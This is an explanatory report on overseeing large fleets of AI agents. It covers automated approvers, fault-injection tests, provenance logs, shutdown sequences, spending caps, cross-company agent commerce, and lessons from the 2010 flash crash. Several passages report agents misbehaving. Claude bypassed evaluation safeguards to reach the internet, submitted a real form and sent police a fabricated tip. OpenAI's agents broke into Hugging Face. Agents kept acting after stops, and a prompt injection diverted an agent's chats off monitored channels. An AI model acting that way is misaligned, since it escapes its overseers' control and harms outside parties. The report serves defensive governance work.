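Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts, and says it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic is comparing the software with real users, who often approve actions by habit or turn the checks off. An approver that misses 17% of dangerous actions is much better than no approver. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

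*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission website, agrees that human review has largely become a ritual but rejects automated oversight as the answer. It argues that companies first deploy agents too fast for people to check, then buy software to check them, even though that software runs on the same kind of model as the agents and shares their weaknesses. Managers and regulators accept its reports as proof of care, and nobody verifies whether the reports are true. The post compares this to credit ratings before 2008, when the businesses being rated paid for their ratings.

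The research on shared errors supports part of this. The comparison with credit ratings is also partly fair, since Anthropic and OpenAI each supply both the agent and its approver, and outside tests found worse results than Anthropic's own. But the claim that nobody can know whether an approver works is too pessimistic, because a company can plant dangerous requests and count how many the approver blocks, as it can with human approvers. The post also predicts that agents will learn to avoid their overseers' attention, but offers no measurements. Its remedy, more reliable models, is out of reach for most companies that use agents.

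The concern about responsibility is harder to answer with error rates. It is clear who decided when an engineer approves a deletion, but if software approves it, the engineer may blame the software, while its developer points to the warning that it can make mistakes. A company that adopts an automated approver should name a person who is responsible for its rules and test results and can switch it off. For high-risk systems in the European Union, an automated approver alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14.

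Some experienced users already let software approve some actions and check others themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns auto mode off when he changes live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands outright, so the software never has to decide whether to approve them.

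The example company could do the same. Its bans would stay in place, the approver would handle routine actions, and people would still decide on deployments and deletions of customer data. For requests in between, the approver could also be allowed to pass the decision to a person. In simulated tests in *The Agent Knew* (2026), model approvers with this option passed on about 25% of 608 requests. At that rate, people would receive 60 of the company's 240 hourly requests. The company could then reduce its reviewers on duty from 12 to three, or keep all 12 and give them more than eight minutes for each decision instead of two.

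## Testing, watching and stopping the whole system

Permissions, handoff checks and approvals each apply to one agent or one action. A company also has to test how its agents behave together, keep track of what they do, and be able to stop them all.

### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Suppose one agent keeps a project's test data up to date and another deletes files that no program uses. Both pass their own tests. When they work on the same code, the first agent creates a data file before it writes the test that needs it. The second agent sees that the file is unused and deletes it, so the first creates it again, and the cycle can repeat all night. Testing either agent alone couldn't reveal this problem, because it arises only when both work on the same code.

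Reid and colleagues describe several causes of such failures. An agent may make wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or intends, or several agents may make choices that are individually sensible but leave the group worse off. These failures often develop over many rounds of interaction, so grading an agent's answer to a question will usually miss them.

The company therefore has to test the whole system with the agents, software and services it will use. It can't test every case, because 200 agents form 19,900 pairs, even before counting larger groups or different orders of events. Most existing methods use simplified simulations, and Reid and colleagues warn that these differ widely from real use. They recommend starting with small tests and making them larger and more realistic as trust in the controls grows.

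### A test sequence

The example company could work through four stages.

1. Run three agents on a copy of the code, with permission only to read files, edit them and run tests. This shows whether the agents understand each other's messages and stop when the job is done.
2. Increase the number to 20 and then 200, working at full speed, and add copies of the package server, the code repository and any shared memory. Some queues, loops and conflicting edits will appear only at this stage.
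3. Break things on purpose, first one at a time and then several at once.
4. Let a few agents do real work with narrow permissions, then add agents and permissions gradually.

Before each stage, the company should decide which results would prevent it from moving on. If it introduces a new model or tool, it needs to repeat at least part of the sequence.

Fault injection means breaking parts of a system on purpose to test it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common faults and how a sound system should respond to each. Reid and colleagues suggest further faults to test, such as tools that return contradictory results.

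| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subagent | Stop a subagent in the middle of its task | The orchestrator notices and reassigns the task |
| Delayed reply | Hold a reply until after the time limit | The orchestrator retries, then asks for help |
| Malformed message | Send a message in the wrong format | The receiver rejects it and reports an error |
| Corrupted result | Replace a correct result with a false one | A checking agent rejects it and the work starts again |
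| Incomplete result | Remove one required field | The receiver asks for the missing information |
| Contradictory tools | Make two tools give different answers | The agent looks for a third source or stops |

How long a fault lasts also matters. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents a program that can make a fault permanent, transient or intermittent. A retry solves the problem if the package server fails for a moment, but if it fails permanently, 200 agents that keep retrying only add to the load. An intermittent fault may lead agents to report that they have fixed something when they haven't. The program's mix of faults is based on 57,240 discussions in 1,774 open-source projects, so it resembles the problems developers have reported.

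### Faults that nobody notices

The most thorough test of faulty messages comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They gave multi-agent systems 100 tasks, such as repairing code and administering a website. Across more than 29,000 runs, they dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between the agents and compared the results with undisturbed runs of the same tasks.

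In 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records, the system carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message's content. No failure was silent when a message carrying evidence to the next agent was lost entirely or missed its deadline. A missing message is an obvious problem for the agent expecting it, but the agent may continue if it receives a readable message with some fields missing. Tests should therefore include removing parts of messages as well as whole ones.

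Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. In one, the final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the required evidence was missing. That would matter to a company that needs to justify its decisions, but it might not matter to one that needs only the answer.

When each result had only one route to the agent making the final decision, about 3% of runs with a fault succeeded. Adding a second route, directly from the agent that did the work, raised this to 53%. Zhou and colleagues designed the second route to carry an undamaged copy, so the improvement shows the value of a spare route rather than of any particular team structure. The second route gives no protection if the same fault reaches both.

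Switching to another model rescued only 0.2–4.5% of the failed runs, compared with 19.3–27.0% for adding the second route. The study used DeepSeek and Qwen models rather than the strongest available, so the gap might be smaller with better models.

### What to measure and why to repeat runs

For each injected fault, the company should record:

- whether the final result meets the original request, since every agent can finish its part and the whole can still be wrong;
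- how many agents, files and memories the fault reached;
- whether any agent noticed, and how long that took;
- how much extra time and money the recovery used;
- whether an agent exceeded its permissions while trying to recover.

Some tasks fail without any fault. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues pair each faulty run with a clean run of the same task and calculate a loss:

$$L = \frac{\text{faulty runs that fail although the clean run succeeded}}{\text{faulty runs whose clean run succeeded}}$$

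If 80 of 100 tasks succeed in clean runs and 20 of those 80 fail when a subagent goes missing, the loss is 25%. The 20 tasks that failed in the clean runs don't count.

A single pair of runs proves little, because the same system can behave differently from the same starting point. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed one model response by one second. This added about one second to the run time of a simple two-agent system. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents develop software together, it added 48 seconds on average, with a median of 14. A few runs must have slowed down far more than the rest, though some of that may have been ordinary variation between runs. A single comparison could therefore have greatly understated or overstated the effect of the delay.

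Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If a company sees no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A fleet that completes 1,000 tasks a day could have as many as 30 failures a day at that rate. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The company can afford that many runs for three agents on a small task but probably not for all 200, so it has to combine many small tests with a few large ones.

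### Containing the test itself

A test can harm people outside it, as happened in OpenAI's incident in summer 2026. Fault injection increases this danger because an agent that can't finish its task in the normal way has a reason to look for another way.

Anthropic found this problem in its own tests. On 23 July 2026, it began reviewing records of its cyber security evaluations, found runs in which Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all the evaluations the same day. It later reviewed other kinds of evaluation and its staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its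 web tool.

Some of these tests mixed practice material with the live internet. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model was given a practice copy of a government form, but the copy didn't load or the model closed it by mistake, and the model submitted the real form instead. Another model, working through example tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

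In October 2026, Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also moved some public tests offline and dropped others, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. It considers their real-world effects minimal.

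An offline test is less realistic, because copies of websites never behave quite like the originals. The example company can make the test more realistic with an email server that accepts messages but delivers none, and credentials that work only on the test services. If a copy breaks, the connection should fail instead of falling back to the real site.

### Recording who affected whom

Suppose the example company sends out invoices with the wrong tax rate. Several records together can explain how this happened.

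| Record | What investigators learn |
|---|---|
| Each running agent's identity and parent | Coding agent C changed the rate, and an orchestrator had started it for an engineer in the billing team |
| Every handoff, with the full message | The orchestrator told C to use the rate in the project notes |
| Every change to a shared file, and who read which version | C read version 7 of the notes, which agent A had written an hour earlier |
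| Each agent's actions and tool results | A had copied the rate from an out-of-date web page |

C's trace alone would make C look responsible. A list of changes to the notes would show A's edit, but not that C had read it, so the company should also log who reads shared files.

Software can use these records to draw a map with an arrow from each agent to the files it wrote, from each file version to the agents that read it, and from the sender of each message to its receiver. Investigators can follow the arrows backwards from the invoices to the web page, then forwards from version 7 of the notes to find other work that may contain the wrong rate. An arrow shows only that one agent could have influenced another, since an agent can read a file and ignore it. Rerunning C several times with and without the note would show whether the note made the difference.

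The identifiers have to survive interruptions. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness for nested agents in which each session keeps its own identifier and its parent's when the harness unloads and later restores it. If these identifiers were lost, a restarted subagent would look like a new one with no history.

Reid and colleagues distinguish incomplete records from complete ones in which the decisive step is hard to find. Better records can help with both problems, but not with diffuse causation, where no single action caused the harm. The company should therefore decide in advance who is responsible for the system as a whole.

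### Why complete logs may still be unreadable

The example fleet takes 288,000 actions a day. At ten seconds per action, a person would need 800 hours to read one day's log. Software can search and summarise the log, but it can miss things. Anthropic used an agent to search the records for its July review, and the search missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including subagents' logs.

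Even a short log can be hard to understand if the reasons for a decision are spread across several agents. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does, although Reid and colleagues still consider it some of the best evidence available. They suggest giving each handoff a plain-language header that names the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose. A reviewer can then follow a run by reading the headers and open the full messages only where something looks wrong.

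The company can test whether this works. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a sample of completed runs and asking what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. The company then measures how accurate and confident the reviewers were, how long they took, and which handoffs they missed. It can also plant errors in the approval queue to test whether reviewers refuse a bad action before it runs.

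The company can test reviewers on runs from the fault tests, because it knows where each fault began. Suppose reviewers get 20 of these runs and correctly trace the fault in 12, taking a median of 45 minutes. They would probably fail to explain many real incidents and would rarely clear up an alert within half an hour. The company could then improve the headers or the map and repeat the test with new runs.

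### Stopping agents in order

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) examines whether the software frameworks used to build agents halt the agents' actions when a person intervenes. After a stop, a cancelled operation can keep running in the background, and a sibling of the stopped agent can keep acting. Training a model to accept being stopped doesn't solve this, because the fault is in the framework. *Stop Means Stop* proposes enforcing stops at a gate that checks each tool call.

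The example company could stop its agents in this order:

1. Pause the agents, blocking new actions, new subagents and scheduled jobs but keeping memory and files for investigators.
2. Revoke their credentials, so that any agent the pause missed can't use other services.
3. Stop subagents together with their parents.
4. Let forgotten agents expire when their time limit runs out.
5. Roll back the damage.

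A pause comes first because it is quick and easy to reverse. If an attacker may have stolen an agent's credential, the company should revoke it at the same time, since pausing the agent doesn't stop someone else from using the credential.

The third step can go wrong even in a well-built system. In the fault tests, a good orchestrator reassigns a task when its subagent disappears, but during a shutdown this would restart the work that someone had just stopped. Before the harness stops any subagents, it therefore has to prevent orchestrators from starting replacements. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent can trigger further activity. It describes a shutdown controller that finds related work through records the agents can't modify, cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.

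Closing the program that started an agent may not stop the agent either. In *Prime Agent*, sessions keep running after the user disconnects, and messages stay queued until their recipient is active again. This is useful for long jobs, but an agent restarted after an incident could act on an old instruction unless someone clears the queue.

The company also has to decide which agents may stop others. *When Child Inherits* (2026) sets out a default rule that an agent can stop only subagents it started directly, while the main orchestrator can stop any agent. The paper also analyses a case in which a subagent could stop its sibling. An agent under an attacker's influence could use such a flaw to shut down the agent that checks its work. People need a way to stop all the agents without going through the orchestrator, because the orchestrator itself may be misbehaving.

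Time limits help when the stop signal gets lost. If each subagent may run for one hour and only its parent can extend that, a subagent whose parent has stopped will end within an hour without anyone having to find it.

Rolling back means returning to a saved state from before the failure. In the tax example, the company would restore the notes and the code, but it would also have to remove the wrong rate from any agent's memory, or the agent could write it into the notes again. Other agents may have done good work with the same files since then, and the map shows which work the company needs to check. *Safe AI Evaluation* points out that a shutdown can't necessarily undo effects outside the organisation. The customers who received wrong invoices would still need corrections.

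The company can test all this with a drill. It starts a test fleet with subagents and scheduled jobs, stops it without warning, and counts the actions that still run. At the example fleet's pace, a shutdown that takes three minutes allows 600 more actions.

### Caps on agents and spending

Caps on subagents, turns and retries limit the damage when nobody notices that something needs stopping. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that use small models, by default allows up to three levels of subagents, five subagents at a time and two retries. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, allows up to 16 subagents per question, 1,200 turns for the orchestrator and 200 for each subagent. One question can therefore use at most 4,400 turns.

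Limits on each agent can multiply across levels. If every agent may start five subagents, three levels allow 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents under one orchestrator. If a failing task may run three times at each of the three levels, the lowest subagent could run it 27 times. A company therefore needs a cap on the whole job as well as on each agent. *ArcticSwarm*'s cap of 16 counts every subagent started during the job, so a subagent that finishes doesn't make room for another.

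An orchestrator and its subagents should share one budget, because otherwise an agent could get more money by starting more subagents. The software also has to reserve the money before each purchase. If 200 agents all see that $10 remains and each spends it, the company overspends by $1,990. When a job reaches its spending cap, the software should pause it rather than end it, so that a person can decide whether the work is worth finishing. Monitoring needs a separate budget so that runaway agents can't use up the money that pays for watching them.

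### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert and let the test continue. In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for the most severe alerts from its monitoring system. The system pages researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

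The 30 minutes begin when staff receive the page, which may be some time after the trouble started. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that detectors first pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, and that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing. Staff may therefore take up to an hour after the activity surfaces to pause it.

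In the example company, the 200 agents would take 6,000 actions during the 30 minutes that staff have to investigate, and 12,000 in the full hour. Most would be harmless, and a single misbehaving agent would take only 30 of the 6,000. But OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, and when agents do this, half an hour is long enough for a method one agent discovers to reach the whole fleet. The company could reduce the risk by immediately holding the suspected agent's irreversible actions and its messages to other agents while staff investigate.

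OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for, but even a much later warning would have been useful. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

### When to stop agents automatically

OpenAI's long-term goal is for software to stop severe problems without waiting for a person. Its developer page *Misalignment monitoring* already shows safety alerts that give a reason and record whether the request was paused. Automatic shutdown prevents the 6,000 actions, but every false alarm interrupts real work.

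Suppose the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one action in 100,000, and each alert stops all 200 agents for 30 minutes. The fleet would be idle about 6% of the time. At one false alarm in 10,000 actions, it would be idle about 38% of the time, and staff would be under pressure to switch the monitor off. Pausing only the suspected agent and nine others in contact with it would cut that 38% to about 3%. The map of which agents affected which is therefore useful during an incident as well as afterwards.

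Whether an automatic pause is worthwhile depends on the probability $p$ that the alert is real, the cost $C$ of a needless pause, and the harm $H$ that the pause would prevent if the alert is real. Pausing is better on average when:

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If a needless pause costs $500 and a real problem would do $50,000 of damage in the next half hour, the company should pause even if the alert has only a 1% chance of being real. If the damage would also be $500, the company should pause only when the alert is more likely to be real than false.

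In the formula, $C$ is fixed, but a pause can do damage if it interrupts an agent halfway through moving customer records. Such jobs should run in steps that either finish or leave nothing changed, so that the agent can stop between them. $H$ is also hard to estimate for a kind of failure that has never happened, which is a reason to pause at lower probabilities than the formula gives.

Pausing is easier to automate than the rest of a shutdown. Software can pause a group of agents in seconds and resume them with little lost, whereas a mistaken rollback can destroy a day's work. A person should decide on rollbacks and restarts, and should find out how the problem began before restarting the agents. OpenAI resumed testing in July before it had found this out.

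## Dealing with agents run by other organisations

A company can pause and inspect its own agents, but not a supplier's. Reid and colleagues therefore classify systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Their August 2026 framework distinguishes three settings:

1. One organisation governs every agent.
2. Several organisations run agents under common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform.
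3. Nobody governs the whole, and agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure.

The setting depends on where a company lets its agents operate, not on how capable they are.

### One purchasing agent in three settings

Suppose the example company tells a purchasing agent to find six test servers. The agent first asks the IT department's stock agent for spare machines, but there are none. It then negotiates with sellers' agents on an online marketplace. If nobody there can deliver in time, it searches the open internet and finds a seller that nobody at the company has heard of.

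| Control | Stock agent, same company | Sellers on the marketplace | Unknown seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox limits | Cover both agents | Cover only the purchasing agent | Cover only the purchasing agent |
| Approvals | A person can approve the transfer and reverse it later | A person can approve the order, but can't reverse it alone | A person can approve the order, but may not know who the seller is |
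| Records | Both agents' traces | The company's half | The company's half, perhaps with a false name for the seller |
| Stop commands | Stop both agents | Stop the purchasing agent, but not an order it has placed | Stop the purchasing agent, but not an order it has placed |
| Who could supply what is missing | The company | The marketplace, through its contract and software | Payment companies, standards bodies and lawmakers |

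Mistakes are harder to undo on the marketplace. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorised its agent to spend $20,000 instead of the intended $10,000. The buyer corrected the limit during the negotiation, but the agent had checked its authority only at the start and agreed to a price above the new limit. The buyer then had to rely on the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period before orders became final would have given someone time to notice the mistake.

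The marketplace could also connect the two companies' records. Each company would sign the record of its own agents' actions, so that any later change could be detected. A signature commits the company to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true.

On the open internet, the seller's agent might send a link and suggest continuing on another chat service. If the purchasing agent agrees, the conversation leaves the channels that the company monitors. Researchers at Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot through it. The company can prevent this by never adding a destination to the allowlist at a seller's suggestion. But it has no way to make an unknown seller keep records or to stop the seller's agent.

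### How a customer's agent changes the setting

A company can reach the third setting without deploying anything new. Suppose it has tested its customer-service agent only with people, and a customer then asks a personal agent to get a refund. The company's agent is now dealing with an agent that the company doesn't control. This is the second setting if the customer has an account and can be relied on to follow its terms, and the third if anyone can write in. Nothing prompts a new review, because the company's software hasn't changed.

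Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent buys goods from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. According to AI Central's *The Checkout Wars*, Angie Chua of Bobo Design Studio did not know her shop was included until January 2026, when orders arrived from unfamiliar email addresses. More than 180 small businesses contacted her with similar complaints. A company whose own agent handles incoming orders might take much longer to notice.

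Companies can offer agents a separate channel but can't make them use it. Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly pass tests that ask visitors to prove they are human. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that such tests have also stopped Meta's shopping agent, Muse, at Walmart, even though Walmart meant to let it in. It is safer to assume that any customer may be using an agent. A company should test its service agent against other agents and limit what it can do for someone it can't verify. For example, it might answer questions about products but not change an account.

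### Failures that no single approver would see

Harmless actions can add up across companies as well as within one, but each company's approver sees only its own side of a transaction.

Many agents may make the same choice at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents on a simulated shopping page. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from its preview to its official release, market share shifted substantially between products, and the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. These models are old, but a model update can still reach many customers at the same time. If 1,000 companies' purchasing agents switched to the same supplier and each ordered six servers, the supplier would suddenly have 6,000 to deliver, while each company's approver would see an ordinary order for six.

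Pricing agents can also react to each other. Suppose one seller's agent always charges 5% more than a rival, and the rival's agent always charges 1% less than the first. Each time both update, prices rise by about 4%:

$$1.05 \times 0.99 = 1.0395$$

If they update once an hour, prices double in about 18 hours. An approver at either company would see a series of small increases that follow the company's own rule.

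Agents can keep prices high without any such mistake. Each may learn that its rivals match every price cut, so cutting prices gains it nothing. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted it. That software didn't use language models, but simulations have found similar behaviour in agents that do. The sellers' approvers have little reason to object, because customers pay the higher prices.

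A company may also be unable to tell whom its agent is dealing with. If the unknown server seller has good reviews from 40 other agents, one person could have registered all 40 agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88. Running many agents isn't necessarily dishonest, but it makes the number of agents recommending a seller very weak evidence. A human approver who sees the same 40 reviews has no better evidence than the agent.

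### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems run by different firms have already caused trouble by reacting to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the timeline from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by the staff of two US market regulators.

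1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software can trade within milliseconds, bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to each other. The official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), calls this a "hot-potato" effect.
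3. The reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.
4. By 2:45:28, the contract's price had fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the buy orders present that morning remained.
5. The exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and they rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The feedback worked through the 9% rule. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900. If traders doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 1,800, even though there were no new buyers.

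Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse. The selling program followed its owner's instructions, and the traders were following their own strategies. Any one firm would have had trouble detecting the danger with its own checks, because the danger came from how the programs affected each other.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value had briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The five-second pause applied to the E-Mini contract but not to individual shares, some of which kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

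### The trading halts that followed

The exchange could pause trading without knowing which firm was at fault or asking any firm to cooperate. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. The quick recovery fits the view that the pause worked, though we can't tell from one pause what would have happened without it.

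US markets also had rules for halting all share trading, but the crash didn't trigger them, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. Regulators then lowered the first threshold from a 10% fall to 7%. A fall of 7% or 13% now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

The exchanges first introduced trading pauses for individual shares and then, from April 2013, price bands. Shares can't trade outside their band, and a larger price movement can trigger a five-minute pause. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original widths as 5% for the shares of large companies and 10% for most others.

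The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made the bands permanent in 2019. Its order, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), cites an analysis by SEC economists which found, with some methods, that the bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings more than the earlier pauses had. The exchanges also cancelled fewer trades. This is good evidence that a venue can limit such failures, although it compares one kind of halt with another.

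The exchanges also needed rules for restarting trading. After heavy trading on 24 August 2015 exposed problems with the bands, they changed the process to avoid repeated pauses. Trading in a share now resumes only after its main exchange has held an auction to set a new price.

### Where the comparison with language-model agents fails

Trading on stock exchanges is unusually easy to halt because every exchange can refuse orders and they can all watch the same price. Purchasing agents use many shops, payment services and message channels, and no operator sees them all. A 7% fall in an index is also much easier to define than the point at which a false claim has spread too far among agents.

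Investigators of the 2010 flash crash had better records than they would have for a similar incident involving AI agents. Kirilenko and colleagues used data that identified the account behind each trade and the order of trades within each second. No comparable record covers agents from different companies, and some of those agents may be using false names.

The trading programs also couldn't change their methods as freely as agents can. The selling program followed a formula, but an agent that meets a halt may look for another shop or another way to pay, much as OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their restrictions. An agent can also follow an instruction hidden in a seller's message, which a program that reads only prices and volumes can't do.

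A language model usually takes seconds to decide on an action, so a platform may have more time to respond than an exchange does. But pausing agents may achieve less than pausing a market if the agents all use the same model. A pause in trading gives buyers with different opinions time to return. A thousand agents with the same preferences could all place the same order again when the pause ends, so a platform should let them resume gradually.

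### Shared message formats and proof of identity

Several shared message formats compete. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to other software, is widely used. Google presented its Universal Commerce Protocol for shopping agents in January 2026 and began using it for purchases in Canada in November. Meta and the software company Sierra published the Personal Agent Protocol in October. AI Central's *The Alexa Exception* counts four competing standards for agent commerce in under five months.

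A shared format ensures that both agents fill in the same fields, but they may interpret those fields differently. The buyer's agent may enter Friday as the deadline, meaning that the servers must arrive by then, while the seller's agent reads it as the day to ship them. Reid and colleagues propose defining such terms in the companies' agreement. Before committing, each agent would also send a structured statement of what it believes they have agreed, and software or a person could compare the two statements.

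Agents can prove their identity in some closed networks, and wider trials are under way. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the card's issuer see that an agent made the purchase instead of the cardholder. Web Bot Auth, available from the internet company Cloudflare, lets agents identify themselves securely to websites.

A general identity system for agents on the open internet is still only a proposal. The technical standards are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted organisation that issues identities to agents. They compare this missing issuer with Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that helped make secure website connections nearly universal. An issuer for agents would also need a way to tell everyone when an identity is no longer valid. Current systems rely on identities that expire quickly, which suits short tasks better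 than agents that run for months.

An identity shows who is responsible for an agent, but not whether that person or company is honest. It would still help with the 40 reviews, because a marketplace could see that they all came from one person and count them as one.

### Limits and halts across a platform

In October 2026, Walmart announced that customers could give each shopping agent its own profile. By default, the customer approves every purchase, but can instead let the agent spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart may still ask for approval of purchases within that limit, and it blocks agents that break its rules, according to the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*.

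These limits don't cover what many customers' agents do together. Reid and colleagues propose that platforms watch for mass switching between sellers and for prices that move together. The platform would first slow the agents down and then, if necessary, pause them. Reid and colleagues would keep the triggers for limits on shared resources secret so that agents can't stay just below them. Stock markets publish their triggers, which lets traders prepare for a halt but also shows them how far they can go without triggering one.

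Halts across several platforms have only been proposed. One marketplace can stop its own trading, but agents may then move to another and cause the same problem there. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt. It is also unclear whether an operator that triggered one would be legally protected from claims by the businesses it interrupted.

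### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Liability agreements differ from one company to the next. They matter because agents still buy the wrong things. In a Visa study described in NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?*, shopping agents built on 22 models failed in about 43% of test runs. More than half of the failures involved a product that didn't meet the customer's stated requirements.

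Target treats an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, and Best Buy also holds customers responsible. But Walmart's returns policy covers cases where an agent doesn't act as intended, and American Express protects customers from eligible charges caused by an agent's mistake. The same error could therefore cost a shopper nothing or the full price, depending on the shop and the card.

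Businesses that trade with each other can settle more of this in a contract. Reid and colleagues suggest naming an arbitrator, agreeing what counts as evidence, and allowing a period for cancellation. The example company should do this before its purchasing agent places an order, because afterwards each side can claim that its own agent acted correctly.

Contracts are less useful when many companies contribute to a harm but no single company's contribution is decisive. If 1,000 purchasing agents overwhelm a supplier, each buyer can point out that it ordered only six servers. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawmakers and legal scholars to decide whether existing law can deal with this.

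Courts are still working out the more basic question of who an agent's actions should be attributed to. Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's site and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. An appeals court set the injunction aside in August because Amazon hadn't shown that the agent, rather than its user, had accessed Amazon's systems. The dispute continues.

### Closed systems or open standards

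A company that wants its agents to deal with outsiders can admit only known partners or join an open system based on public standards.

The argument for a closed system is that its operator can enforce rules. The operator can test agents together before admitting them, require each company to keep records, and suspend an agent that misbehaves. Walmart's planned gateway, for example, would admit approved agents but not let them see payment information. Caution is easiest to justify where mistakes can do serious harm. JPMorgan Chase blocks, where it can, agents that log in with customers' passwords to move money, and its finance chief has called such methods "not secure".

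Closed systems also give their owners power over competitors. Amazon has blocked outside shopping agents while its own agents buy from other retailers. It may lose few sales by doing this, since PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* reports that shoppers completed 59.7% of their most recent AI-assisted purchases on Amazon's website. A small shop that blocked agents would probably lose sales to larger shops. Even Amazon is reportedly reconsidering its block on Muse.

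Open standards let any agent that follows them deal with any business that does too. A small supplier doesn't need a separate agreement and technical connection for every customer's agent, and no single company decides who may take part. Reid and colleagues add that shared mechanisms for identifying and halting agents are cheaper to build now than after many agents depend on systems without them.

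Rules are hard to enforce in open systems. Joining is voluntary, and a dishonest seller can use the correct message format as easily as an honest one. Open systems are better suited to finding sellers than to paying them until they have trusted identities and someone who can exclude offenders.

Companies can use different approaches for different tasks, and even Walmart's gateway uses MCP, a public standard. The example company could let a subagent with no credentials search the open internet for servers, while the purchasing agent orders only from approved suppliers. If the best offer comes from an unknown seller, an employee would check the business and agree terms before adding it to the approved list. This might take a few days, and the company might occasionally miss a bargain, but the purchasing agent would never commit money to an unchecked seller.
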